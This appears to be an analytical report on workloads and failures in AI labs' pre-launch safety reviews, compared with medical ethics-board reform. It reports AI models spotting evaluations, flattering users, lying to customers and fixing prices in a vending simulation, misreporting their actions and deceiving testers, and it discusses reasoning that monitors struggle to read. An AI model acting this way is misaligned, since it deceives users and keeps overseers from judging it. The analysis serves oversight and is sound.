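To calculate its utilisation, a lab needs to know how many days of work each review takes and how many days its reviewers have available. It should record both separately for each kind of specialist, because an average over the whole team would not show if, for example, its virologists were overworked. It should exclude leave from the days available, and record the time spent building tests and doing checks postponed from earlier launches.

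The lab also needs to record when each model reached the reviewers, when they started, when they finished and when it launched. Reviewers may see many snapshots of a model, so the lab has to decide which one sets the arrival date. annawang suggests that a waiting period could start with the first snapshot, the final one or any that is similar enough to the released model. A lab could use any of these definitions for its own records as long as it uses the same one for every release. By Little's law, the average number of open reviews should equal the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in review, so a mismatch means that some of the records are wrong.

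When the launch date is fixed, records of dates and hours don't show whether a team is overloaded, because it will still finish on time. The lab therefore has to write down which tests it plans and how long they should take before anyone sets the launch date, and afterwards record which tests it dropped, shortened or postponed. It should calculate utilisation from the planned work. If a team needs 28 days for each model but gets 12 and uses them all, this method gives a utilisation of 233%, whereas using the days worked would give 100%.

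## How have the labs' evaluations and sign-offs held up?

AI companies publish a fair amount about individual reviews, including some embarrassing details, and journalists and former employees have added more. The companies don't publish workload records that would show whether their reviewers are overloaded. The known cases include two kinds of failure. In a capacity failure, reviewers know how to answer a question but lack the time, people or computing power to do it. In a measurement failure, no test exists that would answer the question, so spending more time on the existing tests wouldn't help.

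Too little review time and inadequate tests are hard to separate as problems, because developing better tests also takes time. But companies can do that work between reviews, and a longer review is a poor substitute for it. Anthropic had both problems when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

### Could Opus 4.6 do a junior researcher's job?

Anthropic's automated tests could show only that a model had not reached the research threshold. A model that fails at tasks lasting a few hours can't do a junior researcher's job, but one that passes may still be unable to, because the job also involves managing weeks of vaguely defined work. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests, so they couldn't establish whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic said it would probably stop using them.

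In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speed-up, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), but less than half that with the standard scaffold. Reviewers can therefore underestimate a model if they test it only with a standard scaffold.

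Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software problems, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 22.5 for being able to do software tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours. Yet it passed most of the tests for a much higher level of ability, so at least some of the thresholds are in the wrong place.

That left the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought the model could already do it.

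Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the worrying answers. Several had seemed to contradict themselves, for example by also doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. All five had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

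It was reasonable to check with these five, but checking only with them could move the result in just one direction. Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question. It also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. The sample was small, too. Even if 16 people chosen at random all say no, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

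The results also depend on who is surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on employees who used Claude heavily, but this one deliberately included others. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some said the model could finish a week's work in less than a day with a little guidance, but they also said it had trouble revising its plans and keeping track of large codebases.

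With more time, Anthropic could have surveyed more people, but I doubt that even 200 answers would have settled the matter. This was mainly a measurement failure, because the employees were forecasting how a model would perform with tools that didn't exist yet, in a job that no test represented well. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

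If Anthropic was wrong, the practical consequences were probably small. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed level 3 security, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a case, which it calls a Sabotage Risk Report, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement like this one.

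Anthropic published the report on 10 February, five days after the launch. According to the system card, Anthropic had prepared the report by launch day, so the people who signed off may have read it before doing so. Outside critics could read it only once the model was in use. That delay looks like a minor capacity failure, since postponing the launch by a week would have fixed it.

### Biology and hacking tests

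Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons was also less clear than the company wanted. Opus 4.6 was its first model to exceed the rule-out thresholds on all six short computational biology tasks. Anthropic relied more on trials with people. In one trial, PhD-level experts used a model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in each plan, up to 18.

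| Model used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Anthropic cited the slightly worse results with Opus 4.6 as part of its case that the model had not crossed the threshold. But participants who had more days got better results whichever model they used, so the newer model may not have been less helpful. Anthropic mentions the different time limits as a possible explanation. A less hurried review could have made the comparison fair by giving every group four days.

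The unequal time limits probably didn't change the conclusion. Anthropic would have treated fewer than 1.8 critical failures as a warning sign, and Opus 4.6's result of 6.6 was well above that. Anthropic had previously set the warning level at 4.5, but lowered it after further analysis and talks with experts. Opus 4.6 was above both levels, but a later model with three failures would count as a warning sign only under the old one.

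Anthropic also had a problem with biology that more testing time wouldn't have solved. It said it had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model and which abilities those people lacked, partly because it couldn't get access to restricted information. Governments can choose whether to share that information.

Anthropic described all its hacking tests as saturated, meaning too easy to track further progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least once in 30 attempts. On CyberGym, which uses vulnerabilities in real software, it succeeded 66% of the time on the first attempt. That score seems too low to call the test saturated, but Anthropic's staff had also seen the model do things in internal testing that neither benchmark captured.

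Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for hacking, so the lack of harder tests didn't block a decision. But it meant reviewers of the next model would start without a good way to measure how much more dangerous it was. In this case, time ran short earlier, in the months when somebody should have been building those tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Its preliminary tests found no severe misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well because it has recognised the test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.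 It also asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

I think Apollo was right to decline, since a qualified all-clear would have been easy to misread. Its decision involved both kinds of failure, because the underlying problem was measurement and the review was too short to build a possible remedy. Apollo couldn't have finished all of that work beforehand, because it had to run its tests on this model to learn how the model reacted to them.

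In its three working days, the UK AI Security Institute found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors, even though it was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. The institute warned that the model might act differently in real use, or sabotage work so rarely that a short series of tests would miss it.

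More testing time would help catch rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 interactions, 100 interactions will probably miss it, while 5,000 will almost certainly reveal it. But if the model misbehaves only when it assigns a very low probability to being tested, 5,000 artificial interactions may be no better than 100. Anthropic has also tried suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. That requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

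OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read this text for signs of deception. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety disclosures that Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor in this way (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). If the text reveals less of what the model is doing, reviewers will gain little by reading more of it.

### Tests that nobody had built

Anthropic's reviewers missed a weakness in Opus 4.5 because the tests that revealed it didn't exist yet. The company first tried these tests, in which the model operates ordinary computer programs, while reviewing Opus 4.6. In one, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. This kind of misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 did similarly badly in the new tests, and by then it had been on sale for more than two months.

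Andon Labs found another problem while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model did very well, partly by fixing prices with competitors and lying to customers about refunds. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, which may explain some of this. The evaluators noticed only because they read what the model had done as well as checking its score, and that reading is easy to cut when a launch is close.

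### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a missing test is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

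OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the new version, the automated test results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because it flattered them. Some of the in-house experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

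OpenAI trusted the good numbers over a vague warning from experienced people, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reviewers ran out of time. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. A sycophancy test would have helped, and so would taking the experts more seriously. Overruling the experts was a failure of sign-off, because the people who made the decision had a relevant warning.

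With Opus 4.6, by contrast, the benchmark results were no longer reassuring, and Anthropic relied on people's impressions. Both companies ended up giving more weight to whichever evidence favoured release. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic had a decent argument that its benchmarks were too easy for the results to prove anything. But companies could avoid the suspicion that they favour convenient evidence by deciding, before the results come in, which evidence will count for more if they conflict.

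After the withdrawal, OpenAI changed its launch process. The tests that could block a launch had mostly dealt with malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It promised to treat deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or an expert's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

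The case also shows that the review workload includes updates to existing models as well as flagship releases. This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and none of them would appear in a count of new models. OpenAI didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Late and missing safety reports

In the same month, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported that OpenAI had launched the model without a system card. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate one. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in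 August.

A missing report doesn't prove that anyone skipped the tests. OpenAI and Google explained the missing reports by pointing to the status of their models, and neither said it had been short of time. But a label like "experimental" is a convenient reason not to publish. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and outsiders can't check the safety review without a published report.

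Reporting has improved since then. Google had a model card ready when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra and now adds appendices for related products, including the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This is a sensible way to address the GPT-4.1 problem, because smaller models get some public documentation without needing a full card.

Cards published on time can contain mistakes. According to the changelog of Astra's card, OpenAI (2026) made a correction on 22 September, 19 days after the launch. It had set up one of the health evaluations wrongly and revised the scores. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 misquoted one of the company's own commitments, and the company corrected the quotation after five days. These are small errors that one more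 careful reading might have caught. I would rather have a card with a visible list of corrections than a polished one a month late.

This evidence makes companies that disclose less look better. Most of the weaknesses in the Opus 4.6 review are public only because Anthropic reported them in its system card, which is more than 200 pages long. The shortage of similar 2026 cases from Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta is therefore only weak evidence that their reviews went well.

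### Launches that OpenAI slowed or cancelled

Companies sometimes delay a launch. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add more safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The extra tests led OpenAI to rate the model's hacking skills as Critical.

OpenAI then significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It first released the model to a limited set of organisations and kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This is the clearest case in the record where time mattered, because the reviewers got several more weeks to answer a question they knew how to answer. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier schedule, it might have released the model with weaker protections and before establishing how dangerous it was.

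Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns about whether the model would stay within the limits that users set and report accurately on what it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests.

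OpenAI cancelled the launch just before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a flagship product. The decision suggests that the company's promise after the GPT-4o episode has had some effect. Problems with honesty and obedience stopped a launch in 2026, whereas a year earlier the company tracked deception mostly to measure progress.

Comparing a model with its predecessor makes the reviewers' job easier. They may not be able to say how much deception is acceptable, but they can often tell whether a new model deceives more than the last one. However, the standard can slip if each model is a little worse and every reviewer accepts a small decline, because nobody ever has to approve the whole change. Anthropic had a similar worry about a set of biology questions with no clear passing score. It thought gradual score increases could hide the crossing of an important threshold,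 so it didn't use the questions as strong evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe.

OpenAI's two decisions are good evidence that safety staff can affect the schedule. They don't show how often management overruled concerns from other reviews, and companies have little reason to announce such cases.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. On 3 October 2026, five days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs.

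Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He didn't blame his former colleagues, whom he described as smart and hard-working. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster.

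The GPT-4o episode shows both the appeal and the limits of OpenAI's trial-and-error method. Within two days, real users exposed a problem that the reviewers had failed to identify, and the company could restore the old model. Some problems probably won't appear until people use a model. But withdrawing the model couldn't take back the advice that people had already received, and it would not undo a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen either. Trial and error works best when mistakes do little harm, and they can do more harm as models become more capable.

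OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The cancelled launch supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back, but it doesn't resolve Robinson's broader complaint, because a company can stop one bad model and still rush the reviews of the others.

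Robinson's account should carry some weight because he oversaw so many of the reports, though others in the same job might disagree. His account also covers problems other than a lack of time. Reuters reports that he thinks AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, a measurement problem that no reviewer can solve in the weeks before a launch. One of his examples, OpenAI's failure to stop an AI from going rogue during testing, happened before there was any release to review, so a longer review before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

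## What slows ethics review boards, and did the single-board reform help?

There are published figures on where the time goes in ethics board reviews, but not in AI companies' reviews. Medical researchers often collected these figures while their own studies waited for approval. In several cases, the boards' deliberations took up only a small part of the wait. This helps explain why a large American reform that replaced many boards per study with one seems to have saved less time than its supporters expected.

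### Where the time goes

In the STAR-2 study, nurses at 14 American hospitals recorded operational failures during their shifts. The coordinating centre in San Antonio already had approval from its own board, and it sent every hospital a ready-made application to adapt. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, counted the working days at each stage. On average, the hospitals took 45 days to submit the application, their boards took 14 to approve it, and the hospitals took another 30 to start the study. The boards therefore accounted for about 16% of the total, and same-day approval would still have left an average of 75 working days.

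This was an easy study to review. It posed little risk, and 12 of the 14 boards used the expedited procedure, without a full meeting. The hospitals also started in three planned waves, so some of the delay was deliberate. Two hospitals put the application aside to deal with other business, such as visits from accreditors. Excluding those two hospitals, the average time to submission was 33 days, still more than twice as long as the review.

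Slow boards also don't explain why many hospitals dropped out of Global PARITY, a study of critically ill children at hospitals with few resources. Of the 91 hospitals that sought approval, only 46 took part. Lopez-Baron, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, asked investigators how long their boards usually took to approve a protocol, and the median was 35 days at the hospitals that took part and 32 at those that didn't. The investigators who dropped out rated lack of time as their biggest barrier. Of the 20 who said whether they had working hours set aside for research, 19 had none.

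Boards' requirements may have influenced whether hospitals dropped out more than the speed of review did. Of the hospitals that dropped out, 52% required a legal review of the protocol, compared with 24% of those that took part. However, fewer than half of the 45 hospitals that dropped out answered the survey, and the approval times are investigators' estimates.

Infrequent meetings can slow a board even when it has few applications to review. In the same survey, the committee met every one to two months at 56% of the hospitals and less often at another 23%. If a committee meets every 60 days, an application that arrives at a random moment waits 30 days on average before anyone discusses it. A request for changes can add another 60 days. An AI company would create the same kind of delay if the people who approve its models met only on fixed dates.

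Contract negotiations can also delay the start of a trial. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) covers nine large heart-disease trials run through the Duke Clinical Research Institute. A hospital or clinic could enrol patients only once it had both ethics approval and a signed contract. Approval took a median of 132 days and the contract 143. About half of the sites signed the contract first and then waited a median of 30 more days for approval. Sites that got approval first waited a median of 46 more days for the contract.

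A faster ethics board opens a site sooner only if its approval is the last one the site is waiting for. If the contract takes 140 days and the board cuts its review from 130 days to 60, the site still opens on day 140. In these trials, the median site took 255 days from receiving the protocol to enrolling its first patient, including about two months after it had all its permissions.

### One board for all the sites

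When a trial runs at 20 hospitals, 20 boards may review the same protocol, and they often disagree about details. The San Antonio board had accepted spoken consent for STAR-2, for example, but 12 of the 14 hospitals used signed forms. Duplicate review is also expensive. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) cites an American calculation that board review for one multicentre trial cost $107,544 directly.

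A single IRB is one board whose review covers every site in a study. Since January 2018, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has required one for most studies it funds in which several sites follow the same protocol. A similar requirement took effect in January 2020 under the Common Rule, the regulations that protect people in federally supported research. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* (Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) notes that officials postponed both requirements more than once to give institutions time to prepare.

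A hospital that gives up its own review signs a reliance agreement, a contract to accept another institution's review. Negotiating a new contract for every study would have cancelled much of the benefit of using a single board, so NIH funded a standard one, SMART IRB. More than 1,080 organisations had signed it by March 2023, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023). A few terms, such as insurance, must still be settled for each study. Hospitals typically accept those terms within two days on IREx, an online platform for managing these arrangements.

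Few institutions gave up their own review while doing so was voluntary. The STAR-2 centre strongly encouraged all 14 hospitals to rely on the San Antonio board, but only one did. Patel and colleagues suggest that local boards felt pressure to oversee research at their own institutions.

### What the other hospitals still have to do

A hospital that relies on another board remains responsible for the safety of study participants on its premises. It has to check that its investigators are competent and that it has the nurses, pharmacists and scanners the study needs. Separate committees may have to approve the use of radiation or hazardous biological material. The hospital also has to tell the single board about state laws and local medical practice.

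Many hospitals manage all these checks through their ethics board's software, so researchers now prepare two applications, one for their own hospital and one for the single board. Some hospitals also repeat the ethics review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in the Federal Register (2022) that the Common Rule doesn't forbid the extra review but gives it no regulatory status.

IREx records show that the single board approved the lead hospital's application in a median of 33 days and each later hospital's in 12. But in 2020, a median of 108 days passed between the lead hospital's approval and the next hospital's application to the same board. Hospital offices took a median of 17 days to document their local checks, and the lead research team took 16 to prepare each application. Serdoz and colleagues think researchers spent most of the remaining time working out their own hospital's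 procedures and filling in its forms.

The reform also requires the lead research team to pass questions and documents between the single board and every other site, a job that often falls to people with no training for it. In March 2022 the organisers of SMART IRB held a workshop on the reform's problems, and nearly all the participants named this burden as a serious obstacle. Some lead investigators don't know about the requirement, or assume that their own board will be the single one, and find out just before the study should start. The workshop's findings are opinions rather than measurements, but the participants came from 47 organisations and included people from reviewing boards, hospitals that rely on another board's review, and regulators.

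For low-risk studies, the new process can take more work than it saves. Most institutions approve such studies through expedited review in under two weeks. Workshop participants wanted more exceptions for these studies and for projects in which each site does something different, such as one hospital giving a drug and another only analysing scans.

Dividing review between a hospital and a single board can also lead investigators to skip part of it. Serdoz and colleagues heard of investigators who began a study once their own hospital had finished its paperwork, not knowing they also needed the single board's approval. Others went straight to the single board, bypassing their hospital. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how common such cases are. But they are worse than delays, because people took part in research that had skipped part of its review.

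### Is one board faster?

The strongest figures in favour of central boards come from the heart-disease trials. Sites that used a central board got approval in a median of 78 days, compared with 165 for sites that used a local one, and enrolled their first patient 88 days sooner. The whole difference in approval time seems to have carried through to enrolment, even though about half of all sites were held up last by their contract and would have gained little from a faster board. Sites with central boards were therefore probably quicker in other ways too. Some of this could be due to differences between academic hospitals and other sites, which Goyal and colleagues did not compare.

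Another favourable comparison has a similar weakness. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) cites a retrospective study by Abbott and colleagues, which found that boards reviewing industry trials under reliance agreements reached a decision in a fifth of the time local boards took. Drug trials used these agreements more often than medical device trials did, and had a shorter median review time (48 days compared with 68). Part of the difference between the boards may therefore come from the trials they reviewed.

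European data seem to show the opposite, although the countries studied meant different things by central approval. Timmers and colleagues followed the protocol for CENTER-TBI, an observational study of brain injuries, through boards in 18 countries. The median time was 138 days for central approval and 50 days for local approval. Central approval covered every hospital in some countries, but in others each further hospital needed either a local check of whether it could carry out the study or a complete second review.

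| System | Hospitals with data | Median days until the study could start |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval only | 10 | 50 |
| Central approval for the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a local feasibility check | 15 | 104 |
| Central approval, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |

The median for local approval comes from only ten hospitals, and two of them, in Serbia and Romania, got approval within a day. Leaving those two out raises the median to about 60 days. That is still faster than any of the central systems, but the countries have different laws and working habits, so the comparison can't show that abolishing a central board would speed up approval. In Norway and Denmark, researchers' replies to the board's questions took up about two thirds of the time before approval, while in France the board accounted for 95% of it.

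The differences among the central systems are more useful. A brief local check added little to the typical wait, while a full second review was associated with a wait almost twice as long. This is also a comparison between countries, and individual waits varied widely, from 58 to 535 days at British hospitals, which needed only the brief check. Still, the pattern fits the American complaint that hospitals lose the benefit of a single board when they repeat its work.

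The boards rejected none of the 66 hospitals' applications and mostly asked for more explanation. The reviews could still be useful, since researchers may write a better protocol when they know somebody will read it, but these outcomes make a second full reading of the same document harder to justify.

In Hunter and colleagues' own case, a shared board saved time after the first approval. They followed a small company that wanted to test a monitoring device at four children's hospitals. The first approval under a reliance agreement took 42 weeks, but the other three hospitals needed an average of four weeks each. Local board processing took another 14 weeks on average. Together, reliance approval and local processing added about six and a half months per hospital. Contracts took even longer, averaging 41 weeks. One trial can't establish what is typical, but the much larger IREx data also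 show a slow start followed by quick additions.

Experience seems to reduce the delay. Three university boards in the NIH-funded Trial Innovation Network act as single boards for other institutions. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median time between inviting a site to rely on one of these boards and receiving its application fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. Throughout, the boards took about two weeks to approve a site once it had applied. The improvement came from people outside the boards learning the procedure, helped by standard steps and a good deal of training.

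None of these studies compares similar trials before and after the American requirement, so none can measure what it achieved. Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) summarize the limited evidence in *Local context review by single institutional review boards* and write that single boards may save time, though perhaps less than people expected. The effect on research participants is even less clear. Johnson and colleagues warn against judging the reform by speed alone. They would count all the time until a site can start, including its local checks, and find a way to measure how well the review protects people.

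Nobody has properly compared the cost of single boards with that of the old system, so the cost is also uncertain. Single boards have needed new software and more staff, and research teams have hired coordinators. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the government could require a single board only for studies with a higher number of sites, such as five or more, instead of two or more. That would make sense if most of the work is in setting up the arrangement, because larger studies would need less setup work per hospital.

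### Who knows about local conditions?

The most common objection to a single board is that it doesn't know the places where the research will happen. State law may set a different age of consent, or a hospital may serve patients who face unusual risks. The Trial Innovation Network's boards found that differences in medical practice could matter even more. Several studies they reviewed compared a new treatment with the usual one, but the usual treatment varied between hospitals. Patients at one hospital could therefore be giving up a better treatment than patients at another, which changed the balance of risks and benefits. The protocols generally didn't mention these differences, and the boards often discovered them by chance while talking to hospital staff.

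Morain and colleagues surveyed 21 experts about considering local conditions in ethics review, in three rounds, showing them the group's answers between rounds. Eighteen of the 20 who completed the second round agreed that considering local conditions should protect the people who take part, and 15 agreed that it should ensure compliance with laws and policies. Sixteen thought that current procedures deal adequately with state and local laws, but only nine thought so about the characteristics of the local population. Unlike laws, which can go on a checklist, a community's reaction to a study is usually hard to predict without somebody who lives there.

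The experts agreed that some studies should be exempt from the single-board requirement but not on which ones. Of the 13 types of study proposed in the survey, a majority supported exempting only non-clinical studies in which the sites do different things. A few also doubted that local conditions often affect people's rights and welfare. The experts still disagreed six years after the NIH requirement took effect, and that matters more than the exact split, because the panel was small and the researchers chose its members.

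STAR-2 is a small example of what local reviewers can contribute. The boards worried that nurses might feel pressure to take part if their own supervisors asked them, so the organisers agreed to keep supervisors out of the process. This improved the study, but it didn't require 14 separate reviews, because the same rule made sense at every hospital. A single board could have asked each hospital for its concerns once and settled them for everyone.

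### Large boards and few inspections

The single-board rules probably also shifted reviews to independent boards, because these have more experience of covering many sites. Independent boards don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that their share of reviews of research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the later part of this rise by restricting research at universities and hospitals.

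Independent boards are also faster. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at universities or other institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few for a reliable comparison, but there are plausible reasons for the difference. Independent boards often meet at least weekly, and they can pay their members and hire more staff. University boards depend largely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and they sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as check that it is safe. Their extra time goes partly to more thorough review and partly to waiting.

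Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, have bought many of their competitors. In 2021 they handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed, or roughly 44% of all drug research reviewed. Some of the people GAO interviewed praised the training and resources that investors had paid for, but most of the experts worried that a focus on profit or speed could make the boards pay less attention to possible harm. A board that depends on repeat business from drug companies also has a reason to please them.

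GAO reported a serious failure by an ethics review board in 2009. Its investigators had invented a medical device and sent a protocol for testing it to three independent boards, one of which approved the protocol. That board later stopped operating.

Government inspections are unlikely to catch many such failures. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year, and the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research supported by the US health department, completed about seven inspections a year. That office didn't finish its first routine inspection of an independent board until 2022, and it found violations. Inspectors mostly check whether boards follow the rules. The FDA took its strongest actions most often over poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether a board made good decisions.

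Neither agency has measured how well boards protect people, partly because no validated way of doing so exists. After decades of compulsory review, regulators can tell how long a board takes and whether it keeps proper records, but not how much harm it prevents. Speed is easy to measure, which makes it a tempting way to judge success.

The FDA nevertheless wants to extend the reform. In September 2022 it proposed requiring a single board for most multi-site research on the products it regulates. It estimated net savings of $87 million to $882 million a year, a wide range that largely reflects how little was known about the effect. The rule still wasn't in force in late 2026, when *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, still described the change as a "potential expansion".

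In June, Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS and Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr. Launch Operation Trialblazer* that the US health department had started a broader campaign against delays. One aim is to persuade companies to run early trials in the United States instead of abroad, according to Gardner (2026) in *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*. The campaign includes an FDA pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner. If the department judges the campaign by how quickly trials start, it should measure the time taken by contracts and local paperwork as well as by board review. Otherwise, it could rush reviewers without saving many days.

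### Could AI evaluators work the same way?

A single board can cover many hospitals because the hospitals all follow the same protocol. The closest equivalent in AI is one model that several governments want to test. For example, the British and American government institutes both examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. If each accepted some of the other's results, neither would have to run every test, and Anthropic's staff would have fewer teams to support.

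Two companies that hire the same evaluator are in a different position because they have different models. A finding that Claude can't carry out a certain cyberattack isn't reliable evidence that GPT can't. Companies could still share the test, the software for running it, and the human experts' scores used for comparison. This would save preparation time, which accounts for much of the delay in ethics review, but each new model would still need to be tested separately.

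A government that relied on another's results would also have to confirm that the evaluator had tested the version people will use, with the same tools and safeguards. These details matter as much as the usual treatment does in a medical trial, as Opus 4.6's results with different scaffolds showed. A government might also want tests in its own languages, or tests based on secret information about weapons that it can't share. If CENTER-TBI is a guide, the governments should agree beforehand on a short list of local checks, since repeating the whole evaluation would lose most of the benefit.

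AI evaluators should expect a slow start. The first reliance approval in the children's device trial took 42 weeks, and at its recent pace Anthropic would release about seven flagship models in that time. That trial involved a small company and four hospitals, so the figure isn't a forecast for AI evaluators. But the delay is a good reason to negotiate the arrangement before any particular model needs testing, and then to use it for many models.

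Standard contracts look like the easiest part to copy. According to Hunter and colleagues, another study of American research centres linked master agreements, which settle the main terms in advance, to a fall in negotiation time from 55 days to 22. Hospitals and drug companies argue about confidentiality, data ownership and the right to publish. AI companies and evaluators have to settle similar questions, as OpenAI and METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A standard access contract could save time and protect an evaluator's right to publish, which a small organisation would no longer have to bargain for alone.

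The main danger of relying on one evaluator is that everyone shares its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have one. If three evaluators each had that miss rate and their errors were independent, all three would miss the ability in only 0.8% of those models, compared with 20% for a single shared evaluator.

Real evaluators aren't independent, because they use many of the same methods. Suppose half of those misses happen because nobody has built a test that would reveal the ability. Adding two more evaluators then reduces the combined miss rate only to about 10%. Extra evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will be flagged by at least one evaluator, and someone has to investigate each one.

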